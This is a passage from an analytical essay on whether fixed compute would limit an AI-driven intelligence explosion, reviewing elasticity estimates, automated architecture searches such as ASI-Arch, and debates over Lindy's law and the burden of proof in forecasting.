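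Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable at all, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Their small experiments could hardly detect this contribution. But it would be worth much less in a software intelligence explosion, where nobody would soon be training with ten times the compute.

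If r mostly reflects better data, forecasts of an explosion assume that data will keep improving. Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same large scrape of the web, and Patel and Han note that selecting from a fixed stock can't keep producing gains indefinitely. If the gains from data stopped and nothing replaced them, r would fall by about two thirds, so it would have to start near 3 to stay above 1. Ryan Greenblatt was more optimistic. He told them that much past work on data consisted of training small models on different selections and comparing the results, which automated researchers could do very quickly.

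Forethought expects data to get harder to improve once AI surpasses human experts. Until then, developers can filter human writing or pay specialists to demonstrate their work. Beyond that level, AI has to produce better examples than any that exist, which takes a lot of computation. Forethought argues that this would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because it would make every later step harder by about the same factor. In the formula, this penalty lowers k but leaves β, and therefore r, unchanged. The argument depends on the penalty staying constant. If it grew with each improvement in data, β would rise and r would fall.

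New architectures would cause a similar delay, which Forethought calls the paradigm tax. Today's models know a great deal about transformers because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. An AI that invented a successor would have no such material to learn from, and current systems learn poorly from a handful of papers. It could match human researchers on the old architecture but fall behind them on the new one until it had generated enough training material about it or learned to manage with less. In the model, the discovery would raise A but temporarily reduce the useful research that each unit of A provides. Forethought would be surprised if the two delays together more than doubled the length of an explosion.

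## Whether AI researchers could find a better architecture with fixed compute

A software intelligence explosion would add a huge number of AI researchers but no chips. The lack of new chips hardly matters for some kinds of work, but nobody knows how good a new architecture is until they have trained it. The extra researchers might therefore think of thousands of promising designs and be unable to test most of them.

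### Why small tests can miss the best designs

In the earlier example of crossing curves, the design with the better exponent did worse than the old one below about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. A team that tests its ideas at 10^17 FLOP would need a run 2,000 times larger just to see the new design match the old one.

With fixed compute, researchers can run fewer tests if each test is larger. A research budget of 10^24 FLOP is enough for ten million runs at 10^17 FLOP, ten thousand at 10^20 or ten at 10^23. Adding researchers could improve the choice of candidates for those runs, but it isn't obvious how far good choices can make up for a lack of runs.

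### Substituting researchers for compute

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose wages double while the price of compute stays the same, and a company wants to get the same research done as cheaply as possible. If it then uses four times as much compute per researcher as before, σ is 2. If it uses twice as much, σ is 1. If it can't change the mix at all, because every researcher needs exactly one cluster, σ is 0.

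The table shows how total research effort changes if the number of researchers grows while compute stays fixed. It uses the standard formula and gives researchers and compute equal weight at the start.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35× | 3,200× |
| 1 | 10× | 100× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

If σ is below 1, adding researchers can't raise research effort above a certain limit. The feedback model in the previous section omits this limit because it counts only researchers as research effort.

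### Two opposite estimates

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It compares each company's research compute per employee with the ratio of its average wage to the rental price of compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to labour over the decade, so if σ were high, compute per employee would have risen a lot.

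The baseline estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, researchers could replace compute fairly easily, and an intelligence explosion would need only the usual condition that r is above 1.

The second version of the model counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. This count is research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run, so the same chips can run fewer such experiments as frontier models grow. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require improvements to become easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

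Both estimates use the same companies and years, but their results differ because they are based on different assumptions about how large an experiment has to be. A unit of compute became much cheaper, but frontier training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The first estimate applies if small tests remain good enough as models grow, and the second applies if tests have to grow with frontier models.

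The data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. Under that assumption, every company had enough research compute each year for a third of a frontier run, and the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They warn that the second estimate could therefore be "badly wrong". The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

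Their one argument against the baseline model is that controlling for training compute changes the estimate, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right measure. But research compute in their data is training compute divided by three, so the control is also part of the outcome variable, and the estimate could have changed even if the baseline model were correct. Another check, which calculated compute prices differently, lowered the baseline estimate to 0.89. They describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but this one moves the estimate below 1, the dividing line in the theory.

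A single σ may not describe all AI research, because checking faster code takes far fewer resources than checking a new architecture.

### How much compute past innovations needed

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the compute used to develop 36 innovations in the pretraining of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine took a negligible number of operations, but some of these still needed many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many processors, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

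About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100s. All the training runs in the 2017 transformer paper used a single machine with eight chips and together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, one 500,000th of GPT-4's training compute.

The transformer is an encouraging example for a search with fixed compute. It seems to have had a better exponent than the LSTM, but Gundlach and colleagues found that it was already well ahead at small budgets, so its inventors didn't need a large experiment to notice that it was good. A better exponent is hard to find only if it comes with a constant that is worse or about the same.

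Barnett would probably have missed such designs, because he could count only published innovations, which tend to be the ones that look good in tests that use little compute. His figures also leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to check whether an innovation still helps at scale. For a scale-dependent gain, those checks may take the most compute.

One of his trends does count against the view that research needs near-frontier experiments. The compute used for innovations that needed more than a negligible amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while frontier training compute grew four- or fivefold. The experiments that introduced new methods therefore became smaller relative to the frontier, though they still grew in absolute terms. If the 2.5-fold growth continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, more than Chinchilla's entire training run.

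### When small runs predict large ones

Researchers may not need large tests if they can fit a curve to small ones. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second model as a multiplier on the number of experiments. If results at a thousandth of frontier scale carry over to full scale, the same compute allows a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed multiplier doesn't change their estimate of σ or their conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers learned to extrapolate from smaller and smaller runs, the multiplier would grow, and the same chips would support a growing number of useful experiments.

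A thousandth of a frontier run is still a lot of compute. For Grok 4 it would be 5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as Chinchilla's training took.

Random error in the fits isn't the main obstacle to extrapolating further. Chen and colleagues reported standard errors of 0.001 on two exponents near 0.11. With errors of that size, extending the curves over another five tenfold steps would add only about 16% uncertainty to the compute multiplier. Their forecast for a larger run was also close. Such forecasts have a good chance of being right when the researchers have tuned each design at several sizes, the architecture and data stay the same, and the target isn't many tenfold steps away.

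Small runs are misleading, no matter how many there are, when they lack something that matters at large scale. They would have missed most of the gain from following Chinchilla's recommendation on model size. A test on short passages can't reveal an advantage on long ones, and some designs become unstable only when they are large.

Extra researchers could still help by tuning designs more carefully, working out theoretically why a design ought to scale, or looking for measurements in small models that predict the behaviour of large ones. So labour can probably replace some compute even in architecture research. How much it can replace depends on whether good explanations of scaling exist and can be tested with little compute.

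### ASI-Arch

AI systems that search for architectures could, in principle, show how much a better architecture can improve results with fixed compute. The best-known attempt is ASI-Arch, a system built from several language models and described in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). One model proposes a design and writes the code, others debug and train it, and another analyses the result and stores the lessons for later rounds. The system also draws on summaries of about 100 papers by human researchers.

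ASI-Arch searched for forms of linear attention, a substitute for ordinary attention that takes less computation, and used an existing form, DeltaNet, as the baseline. It ran 1,773 experiments with 20-million-parameter models trained on a billion tokens of text, and 1,350 candidates beat DeltaNet. The researchers tested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as better than existing designs. They then trained five with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens.

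The best of the five averaged 52.01 over 14 tests, 0.97 points above DeltaNet's 51.04. The smallest gain among the five was 0.07 points. Mamba2, a strong design by human researchers, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points. Gated DeltaNet, which its human inventors had presented as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it, so differences of half a point in this comparison mean little.

The new designs also processed 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet in training and used 42% to 99% more memory. Each model trained on the same amount of text rather than for the same amount of time, so a DeltaNet model trained for as long as the new ones might have closed part of the gap.

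An earlier version of the paper described a scaling law for scientific discovery, based on a chart where the number of successful architectures rises almost in a straight line with the number of experiments. About 6% of the experiments led to a design that met a fixed standard, and a process that learned nothing and succeeded 6% of the time by luck would produce the same line. The chart doesn't show that the best design improved, or how loss falls with compute. To show that ASI-Arch had found a better scaling law in the usual sense, the researchers would have had to train its designs at several compute budgets and fit their exponents.

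The search would also tend to miss a design with a better exponent and a worse constant. Candidates had to beat DeltaNet at 20 million parameters to advance, so the system would have dropped any design that did worse than DeltaNet at that size but better at larger ones. Filtering at a small size made sense, because training every candidate at the final size would have taken about a thousand times as much compute as the search did. At six operations per parameter per token, each search run took about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP, and training the five finalists took nearly three times as much compute as all 1,773 search runs.

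A language model sorted the system's ideas by origin. It traced about half to the human papers and most of the rest to the system's own earlier experiments, and it rated 10% as original. In the best 105 designs, which mainly combined familiar parts such as gates and convolutions, it rated only 7% of the ideas as original.

### Later searches

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same architecture results again. Several researchers worked on both papers, so the second isn't an independent check.

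Among the newer searches, only that of Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026), described in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, is claimed to improve scaling itself. Their agents at Meta arranged existing building blocks into new designs, tested them at around a million parameters and scaled the best up to between 350 million and 3 billion. They report that one design "scales 54% faster" than Llama 3.2. If the 54% referred to the compute exponent, the improvement would be bigger than the one from LSTMs to transformers, which would be astonishing for a rearrangement of known parts. A claim that large needs well-tuned baselines and replication by another group. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)*, people defined the search space and the building blocks, and Meta had released neither code nor model weights when the paper came out.

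The newest of these searches may be the most careful. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave sixteen copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems, and let them build on one another's results. In 80 rounds, the AI team trained and evaluated 63 candidates at 150 million parameters. Each candidate got the same compute, and the researchers excluded any design that took 20% longer per step than the baseline, GDN2. The winner adds a second, simpler memory to GDN2 and updates that memory first.

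The researchers then trained the winner and GDN2 at 1.3 billion parameters, with nearly 60 times the compute. The new design was still ahead in every category, but its lead in loss on Wikipedia text fell from 0.032 to 0.020 nats, and its lead on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 0.045 to 0.016. The lead would also shrink if the design improved only the scaling law's constant and not its exponent, because reducible loss falls as compute grows. Two sizes aren't enough to fit an exponent, and these figures give no evidence that the new design has a better one.

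The same experiment also gives some evidence that better-organised researchers can partly replace compute. Without the scientific backgrounds, the agents' best design scored about half as high as the full team's on the measure that guided the search, although they had the same number of rounds and trained slightly more candidates. They found their best design in round 22, while the full team found its best in round 68. But Liu and colleagues report only one search under each condition, so one lucky discovery could explain the difference.

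More rounds don't always help. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), which used small and medium-sized tasks, a language model quickly found a strong architecture but then made little further progress, and a conventional automated search did better from that point on. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analyses 10,469 experiments in which two agents looked for a way to detect collisions in dashcam video. The agents found a combination that no person had suggested, but both of its main parts already existed. The paper also reports a power law, again for how the search improved with the number of experiments.

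Searching for better exponents directly would take more compute, but still a small share of what a large company has. Suppose researchers trained each candidate at five budgets, evenly spaced on a log scale from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, with ten runs at each budget for tuning. That would take about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP per candidate, or 9 × 10^22 for 63 candidates, less than a five-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. A leading company could therefore run this search even with fixed compute. Testing whether an advantage lasts over the six or seven orders of magnitude between those runs and the frontier would take far more.

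### What automated researchers can do so far

Laboratories report large benefits from using AI in their own research. Anthropic's engineers reported the fourfold productivity gain mentioned earlier, and OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Neither claim is about finding new methods. Cunningham and colleagues have asked companies to publish what share of technical advances AI produces and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models. Those figures would help researchers estimate both the state of automation and the size of σ.

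In outside tests, AI agents have been good at engineering but rarely inventive. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 36 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips or improving a small model, with 2 to 12 hours for each. The models nearly always produced working code, but they were much worse at quickly choosing a direction that led to a strong result. Language models then judged each model's best solution to each task and rated three of the 252 as new approaches.

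Other groups report agents that beat human results on well-defined engineering problems. Prime Intellect's agents did so on the task of training a small model of GPT-2's quality as fast as possible, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found changes that cut a large language model's training time by 1%. Faster code eases the shortage of compute by letting researchers run more experiments on the same chips. But speeding up an experiment doesn't make its results a better guide to what will happen at a larger scale.

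Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to discovery. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished conference papers, six days, computing resources and $3,000 to run the model. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, had similar problems.

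The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample, neither was about language-model architectures, and GPT-6 Astra has come out since. But one failure matters a lot for architecture research. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the human authors, then rejected them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the money for running the model. An AI researcher with the same habits would discard a design whose advantage appears only at scale, even with enough compute to test it properly.

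## Who has to prove what

No AI system has yet found an architecture with a demonstrably better scaling law, and nobody has shown that AI systems can't find one. Much of the dispute about future architectures rests on similarly little evidence, so each side asks the other to prove its case and expects to win if the other can't.

### Three meanings of "burden of proof"

In debate, whoever makes a claim has to support it, and their opponent doesn't have to show that it is false. This rule keeps arguments orderly but has little to do with what is likely. "Scaling laws will hold for the next architecture" and "the next architecture will break them" are both claims, so anyone who asserts either one has to give reasons, while someone who says only "I don't know" does not.

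Planning requires probabilities, so a forecaster has to assign them. The burden of proof then depends on a claim's prior probability, which is how likely the claim was before the evidence came in. A less likely claim needs stronger evidence. Raising a probability from 20% to 50% takes evidence that is four times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false, while raising it from 1% to 50% takes evidence that is 99 times as likely.

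When someone has to act under risk, the burden of proof depends on how bad each mistake would be. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 5%. Anyone who wants to skip the precaution should therefore show that the chance is lower than that, but taking it doesn't require showing that the loss is likely.

Suppose someone predicts that an architecture as big an advance as the transformer will appear within three years, and that it would cause the $20 million loss. In a debate, the person making the prediction has to provide evidence for it. If the prior probability is 25%, a figure explained below, both someone who confidently expects the architecture and someone who rules it out need evidence. Since 25% is five times the threshold for taking the precaution, anyone who wants to do nothing has to justify that.

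### Alexander's case against the sceptics

The blogger Scott Alexander, who also wrote the story in *AI 2027*, puts the burden of proof on people who expect progress to stop. His May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, replies to the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that climbs faster and faster, then levels off.

Alexander agrees that AI progress has to level off at some point, but objects to the assumption that it will do so before AI becomes dangerous. He gives examples of forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would level off. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to steady, and energy forecasters predicted year after year that solar power growth would level off. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted curves to data from the research organisation METR, which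 measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The team predicted a slowdown, and by Alexander's account the next model released proved them wrong.

He thinks the best forecasts come from understanding what drives a trend. For people who don't understand it, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, under which a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Someone who claims that AI will never reach a certain level then has two options. They can present a model of AI progress that accounts for things like data-centre growth and algorithmic efficiency, and explain where existing models go wrong. Or they can treat AI as a black box, but then they should explain why they don't accept Lindy's law.

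In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted *a* years has an *a*/(*a* + *b*) chance of lasting at least *b* more. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so *a* is 7. That gives a 7/9 chance that the trend lasts at least another two years and a 2/9 chance, or 22%, that it ends sooner.

The formula comes from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random point in its duration. We then have a 2/9 chance of being in its last two ninths. If we are, the seven years so far are at least seven ninths of the total, so the trend will last at most nine years, with at most two left.

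A second essay, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, applies the same rule to the claim that human-level AI needs a new paradigm. Alexander counts the transformer as a paradigm, although this reference defines it as an architecture. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance (3/12) of an equally big advance within three years. He dates modern deep learning from 2010, which gives about the same chance (5/21, or 24%) of an advance as big as deep learning within five years. People who expect language models to be enough often predict human-level AI on about the same timescale, so he concludes that needing a new paradigm is no reason to stop worrying.

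But a 25% chance of another advance as big as the transformer is a 25% chance of human-level AI only if that advance supplies what is still missing. The people he is arguing with say the transformer didn't supply it.

### What Lindy's law assumes

In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) explains a gap in the argument from a random moment, which the physicist J. Richard Gott had used to predict the lifespans of everything from Broadway plays to humanity. Caves accepts that if we come across things at random moments, about half of them will be in the first half of their lives. But the chance that something of a known age will reach twice that age depends on how long things of its kind last, so it isn't necessarily 50%.

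In 1999 Caves found six dogs that were over ten years old. For each one, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By the formula, each dog had a 50% chance of living that long, so Gott should have expected to win $3,000 in total. He declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

When we know something's age, the formula is right only if the probability of a total lifetime T falls off as 1/T², which means there is no typical lifespan. Dogs have a typical lifespan, and Caves thinks most human activities have identifiable timescales too. He recommends the formula only when nobody can identify a timescale.

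*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) gives a more persuasive derivation. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but we don't know what it is and consider every value from zero up to some maximum equally likely. Each year the trend survives is evidence that the chance is low. After enough years, this gives Alexander's formula, even though the trend's actual chance of ending has not changed.

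If the yearly risk of the trend stopping grows in proportion to the trend's age, the chance of it surviving two more years drops from 7/9 to roughly (7/9)², so the chance of it stopping in that time rises from 22% to about 40%. If the risk grows exponentially, as the risk of death does for people in old age, Lindy's law no longer applies. The AI trend's risk could grow this way, because keeping the trend going takes exponentially more compute each year. Nobody has shown how the risk of stopping depends on the cost.

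The way people state the law is also somewhat ambiguous. Alexander writes that a trend will continue "on average" for as long as it has already lasted, but his 22% depends on this being the median, not the mean. Ord shows that only one of the two can always equal the trend's age. If the mean does, the 22% becomes 40% and the 25% becomes 44%. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what the distribution behind his 22% would mean for AI, so it is best to treat the number as an illustration.

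The rule still has its uses. Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend it for cases in which we know little else. They imagine a park visitor who knows nothing about geysers and sees one that has been shooting for minutes and another for years. It seems natural to expect the older one to continue longer, and Alexander tells a similar story. The philosopher Elliott Sober had objected that people without data should get some. Monton and Kierland reply that data can be hard to get and that people may use the rule until they have some, though they agree that data should take precedence over the rule.

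At Epoch AI's growth rates, the share of the chip supply that one frontier training run needs doubles every year, so a run that used 1% of the supply would need all of it in under seven years. A sceptic who points this out has given a specific reason to expect the growth of training compute to slow down, which meets Alexander's demand for a model, at least for compute. But this argument doesn't show when capabilities will stop rising, because better algorithms could make up for some of the lost growth.

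### Which trend, and since when

The start date matters as much as the formula. Alexander calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary choice, and his list of landmarks includes several other possible start dates.

| Trend counted from | Age in 2026 | Chance it ends within two years | Chance it lasts ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 11% | 62% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 18% | 47% |
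| The scaling era, 2019 | 7 | 22% | 41% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 50% | 17% |

The default also depends on how far away the worrying level is. If AI would reach it after two more years on the current trend, Lindy's law gives a 78% chance that the trend lasts long enough. If it would take seven years, the chance is 50%, and if it would take 14, the chance is one third. Alexander's rule therefore favours him only for levels less than seven years ahead. Beyond that, the person who expects the trend to get there is making the less likely claim. (AI could still reach the level later, at a slower pace.)

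One reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested dividing the burden. Sceptics would have to explain why progress should stop at its present stage, and AI companies would have to keep it going in practice. Like Alexander's percentages, this suggestion is about the growth of capabilities, not loss curves.

### Whether exponential trends usually continue

Alexander's forecasters all predicted a bend too early, but examples of the opposite mistake are easy to find. World population growth sped up for a long time, but the growth rate peaked in the 1960s, and the population has since grown almost linearly, by about a billion people every twelve years. A forecaster who in 2009 expected Spain's economy to keep growing as it had before the financial crisis would have overestimated it for the next decade. To find out whether exponential trends usually continue, someone would have to choose a sample of trends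 in advance and count how many did, because a list of memorable failures doesn't show how common failures are.

Early data from a trend can't show where it will level off. The first part of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential, and if one fits a sigmoid to it, small changes in the data enormously change the estimated ceiling. It is therefore unreasonable to demand that a sceptic estimate the ceiling from the data alone. That requires some knowledge of the mechanism. With Moore's law, for example, physicists could tell roughly where transistors had to stop shrinking, because a transistor can't be smaller than an atom.

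The best argument for trusting such trends is that people who look for limits tend to examine one driver at a time. They may be right that it will stop producing gains but wrong about the trend, because another driver replaces it. Alexander's example is the airspeed record. By his account, three or four generations of engines, including propellers and turbojets, raised it. Each kind improved until it reached its limit, then a better one replaced it. The last reached about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough reason to pay for another, and the record still stands.

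Both sides can use this example. A forecaster who knew only about propellers would have set the ceiling on aircraft speed far too low, and one who extended the whole record would have predicted speeds that no aircraft has reached. The example also doesn't support the idea that scaling laws carry over to new architectures. The record kept rising because each new engine could exceed the limits of the one before. If AI capabilities keep rising because new architectures do the same, that is a reason to doubt that the transformer's scaling law will describe its successors.

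Long gaps can also separate one S-curve from the next. AI research had two slumps, which began around 1974 and 1987 and together lasted almost two decades. But they are hard to see in a chart of computer chess performance, so whether progress stalled depends on which trend you choose.

### Whether a new paradigm would start where language models stop

In his second essay, Alexander argues that extrapolating from language models may work even if those models never reach human level. Companies won't risk a new paradigm while language models still get better with scale. If scaling stops helping, he expects a few months of confusion in which companies try out ideas they already have. Once one of them works, he expects progress to continue from where language models left off, at the same rate. He doesn't expect a long wait before the new method is useful, because most of the five years between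 the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the large computers now exist.

The starting point is plausible as a lower limit, since companies have little reason to switch to a worse system. But the argument assumes that a workable alternative is available when companies need it, and in the airspeed example nobody developed one. The transformer doesn't fit the pattern very well either, because it took over by being better than LSTMs while they were still improving. The LSTMs that Hestness and colleagues tested were still getting better with more data in 2017, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that transformers were already about 77 times as efficient at that year's budgets.

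The claim about the rate has less support. A design with a better exponent would improve faster with compute than language models do, and the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes predicts would jump far above them. A new paradigm could also start at the same level and improve more slowly. Alexander doesn't explain why the rates would be equal, although growth in compute and research staff would probably continue under a new paradigm and sustain some of the progress.

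His timeframe of a "few months" makes the argument testable. If language models stopped improving and nothing replaced them for two years, he would have been wrong.

### Which claims can fail a test

Evidence can do little to support a claim that is compatible with any result. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish two versions of the scaling hypothesis. In the weak version, test loss falls as a power law in training compute, which could turn out to be false if, for example, loss stopped falling. In the strong version, new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They consider this version unfalsifiable in its current form because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If an ability fails to appear, a believer can always answer that the model was too small.

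They also call the weak version uninteresting, because people care about loss mainly for what it might reveal about abilities. They give a range of 0.1 to 0.35 for the exponent, close to the range that Hestness and colleagues found by varying data rather than compute. If that range is taken literally, the compute exponent of about 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found would already have refuted the hypothesis. To be testable, even the weak version has to specify the architecture, the data, the range of compute and how to treat the floor.

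Claims about abilities have become easier to test since 2024. METR's measurements give forecasters a number to predict, and the Wharton team's prediction was specific enough to be proven wrong soon afterwards. Registering hypotheses and methods before an experiment, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend, would also help.

Whether evidence can prove or refute a claim about architectures depends on the claim's form. One exception would refute the claim that every architecture follows the transformer's scaling law, but no number of experiments could prove it. The claim that some architecture beats that law needs only one example as proof. Failed attempts can't refute it unless it sets a deadline, because a later design might succeed.

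### The burden, claim by claim

The dispute contains at least five claims, which need different evidence.

1. The loss law will hold for transformers at ten times the compute. Here the doubter has the burden. Loss has followed a power law over many orders of magnitude, and Chen and colleagues forecast a run with about eight times the compute of their earlier ones to within 0.03 nats, though with a modified transformer. A doubter needs a specific reason, such as a shortage of fresh text. The forecaster can settle the matter by publishing a predicted loss before the run, along with a margin of error. The margin has to be narrow. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, ten times the compute would lower Chinchilla's loss by only about 0.05 nats.

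2. The same law will hold for any architecture. The burden is on whoever makes this claim, and the evidence is already against them, because LSTMs appear to have a lower exponent than transformers. If each architecture may have its own constant, exponent and floor, the claim is much safer but hardly helps a forecaster, who doesn't know the new values. The best support would be a theory that correctly predicted the exponents of very different designs before anyone measured them. Independent groups could also choose the designs in advance, tune each one, test it over several orders of magnitude and report the failures. A narrower claim, that networks much like today's will have about the same exponent, needs less evidence and already has some.

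3. Some architecture will beat it. If a better constant is enough, this is probably true already, since the xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every budget in one large study. If it takes a slightly better exponent, a replication of Chen and colleagues' result against a well-tuned transformer would be enough. Someone who expects a thousandfold gain has a much heavier burden. They would need a working system, tested at several budgets on tasks where researchers also know how much compute the old method needs. But anyone who says that no such system is possible has a heavy burden too. They would need a proof that no learner can do much better, and current theories of scaling don't provide one.

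4. One will do so by a given date. Whoever makes a confident prediction about the date has the burden, whether they expect the architecture or rule it out. Lindy's law gives a 53% chance of a transformer-sized advance within ten years, so ruling one out for a decade needs evidence as well. The formula is a weak guide, though, since its 95% interval for the wait runs from twelve weeks to 351 years. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and this seems at least as true of an architecture that nobody has found. A prototype with a measured scaling curve would be much better evidence than the age of the transformer. A count of past advances would also help, if the researchers decided beforehand how large an advance had to be.

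5. AI research will find it. This claim needs the most evidence. It requires that the architecture exists and also that AI systems can recognise it with the compute they have. A software intelligence explosion requires high enough returns to research as well. An AI-run search could meet the burden by producing a design whose advantage over a well-tuned transformer grows across several budgets and holds up when an outside group repeats the test. No published search has done this. Companies may have better evidence, and if they make this claim, they should publish what their systems found and how much compute it took.

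Decisions about risk can reverse the burden of proof. A company that hands most of its research to AI systems can't justify weak oversight by pointing out that nobody has proved the systems will find a better architecture. If oversight takes little effort and a mistake would do serious harm, the company has to show that such a discovery is unlikely. A long halt to research would be much more disruptive than an extra round of testing, so only a higher probability of such a discovery would justify it.

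### How each side shifts the burden

Someone who doubts that the well-tested scaling law for transformers applies to other architectures can fairly ask for evidence that it does. They have to produce an architecture that breaks the law only if they claim that one exists. Yet people who trust the law often defend it for transformers, then use it to forecast every kind of AI and ask anyone who objects for a counterexample.

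Alexander's two essays also make it possible to shift from one argument to the other. If language models keep improving, the trend continues, and if they stop improving, a new paradigm continues it. Anyone who accepts both arguments should state in advance how long a stall would have to last to change their mind.

Doubters also shift the burden of proof. Some treat the lack of tests on undiscovered paradigms as a sign that a vastly more efficient one is likely, and others as a sign that human-level AI must be far away. The lack of tests supports neither conclusion. Byrnes expects early versions of his algorithm to look unimpressive and attract little attention. He may be right, in which case a lack of visible progress would hardly count against his view, but it wouldn't support it either.

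People can make a similar switch when they argue about risk. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that people who fear AI sometimes call a catastrophe unlikely but still likely enough to act on, and at other times call it almost certain. Someone replied that these are often different people, and that a person who believes the risk is 90% can honestly argue for a policy on the grounds that the risk is at least 10%. That's fair, as long as they don't treat agreement on the policy as agreement that the risk is 90%. A critic who shows that 90% is too high still has to show that the risk is too low to justify the policy.
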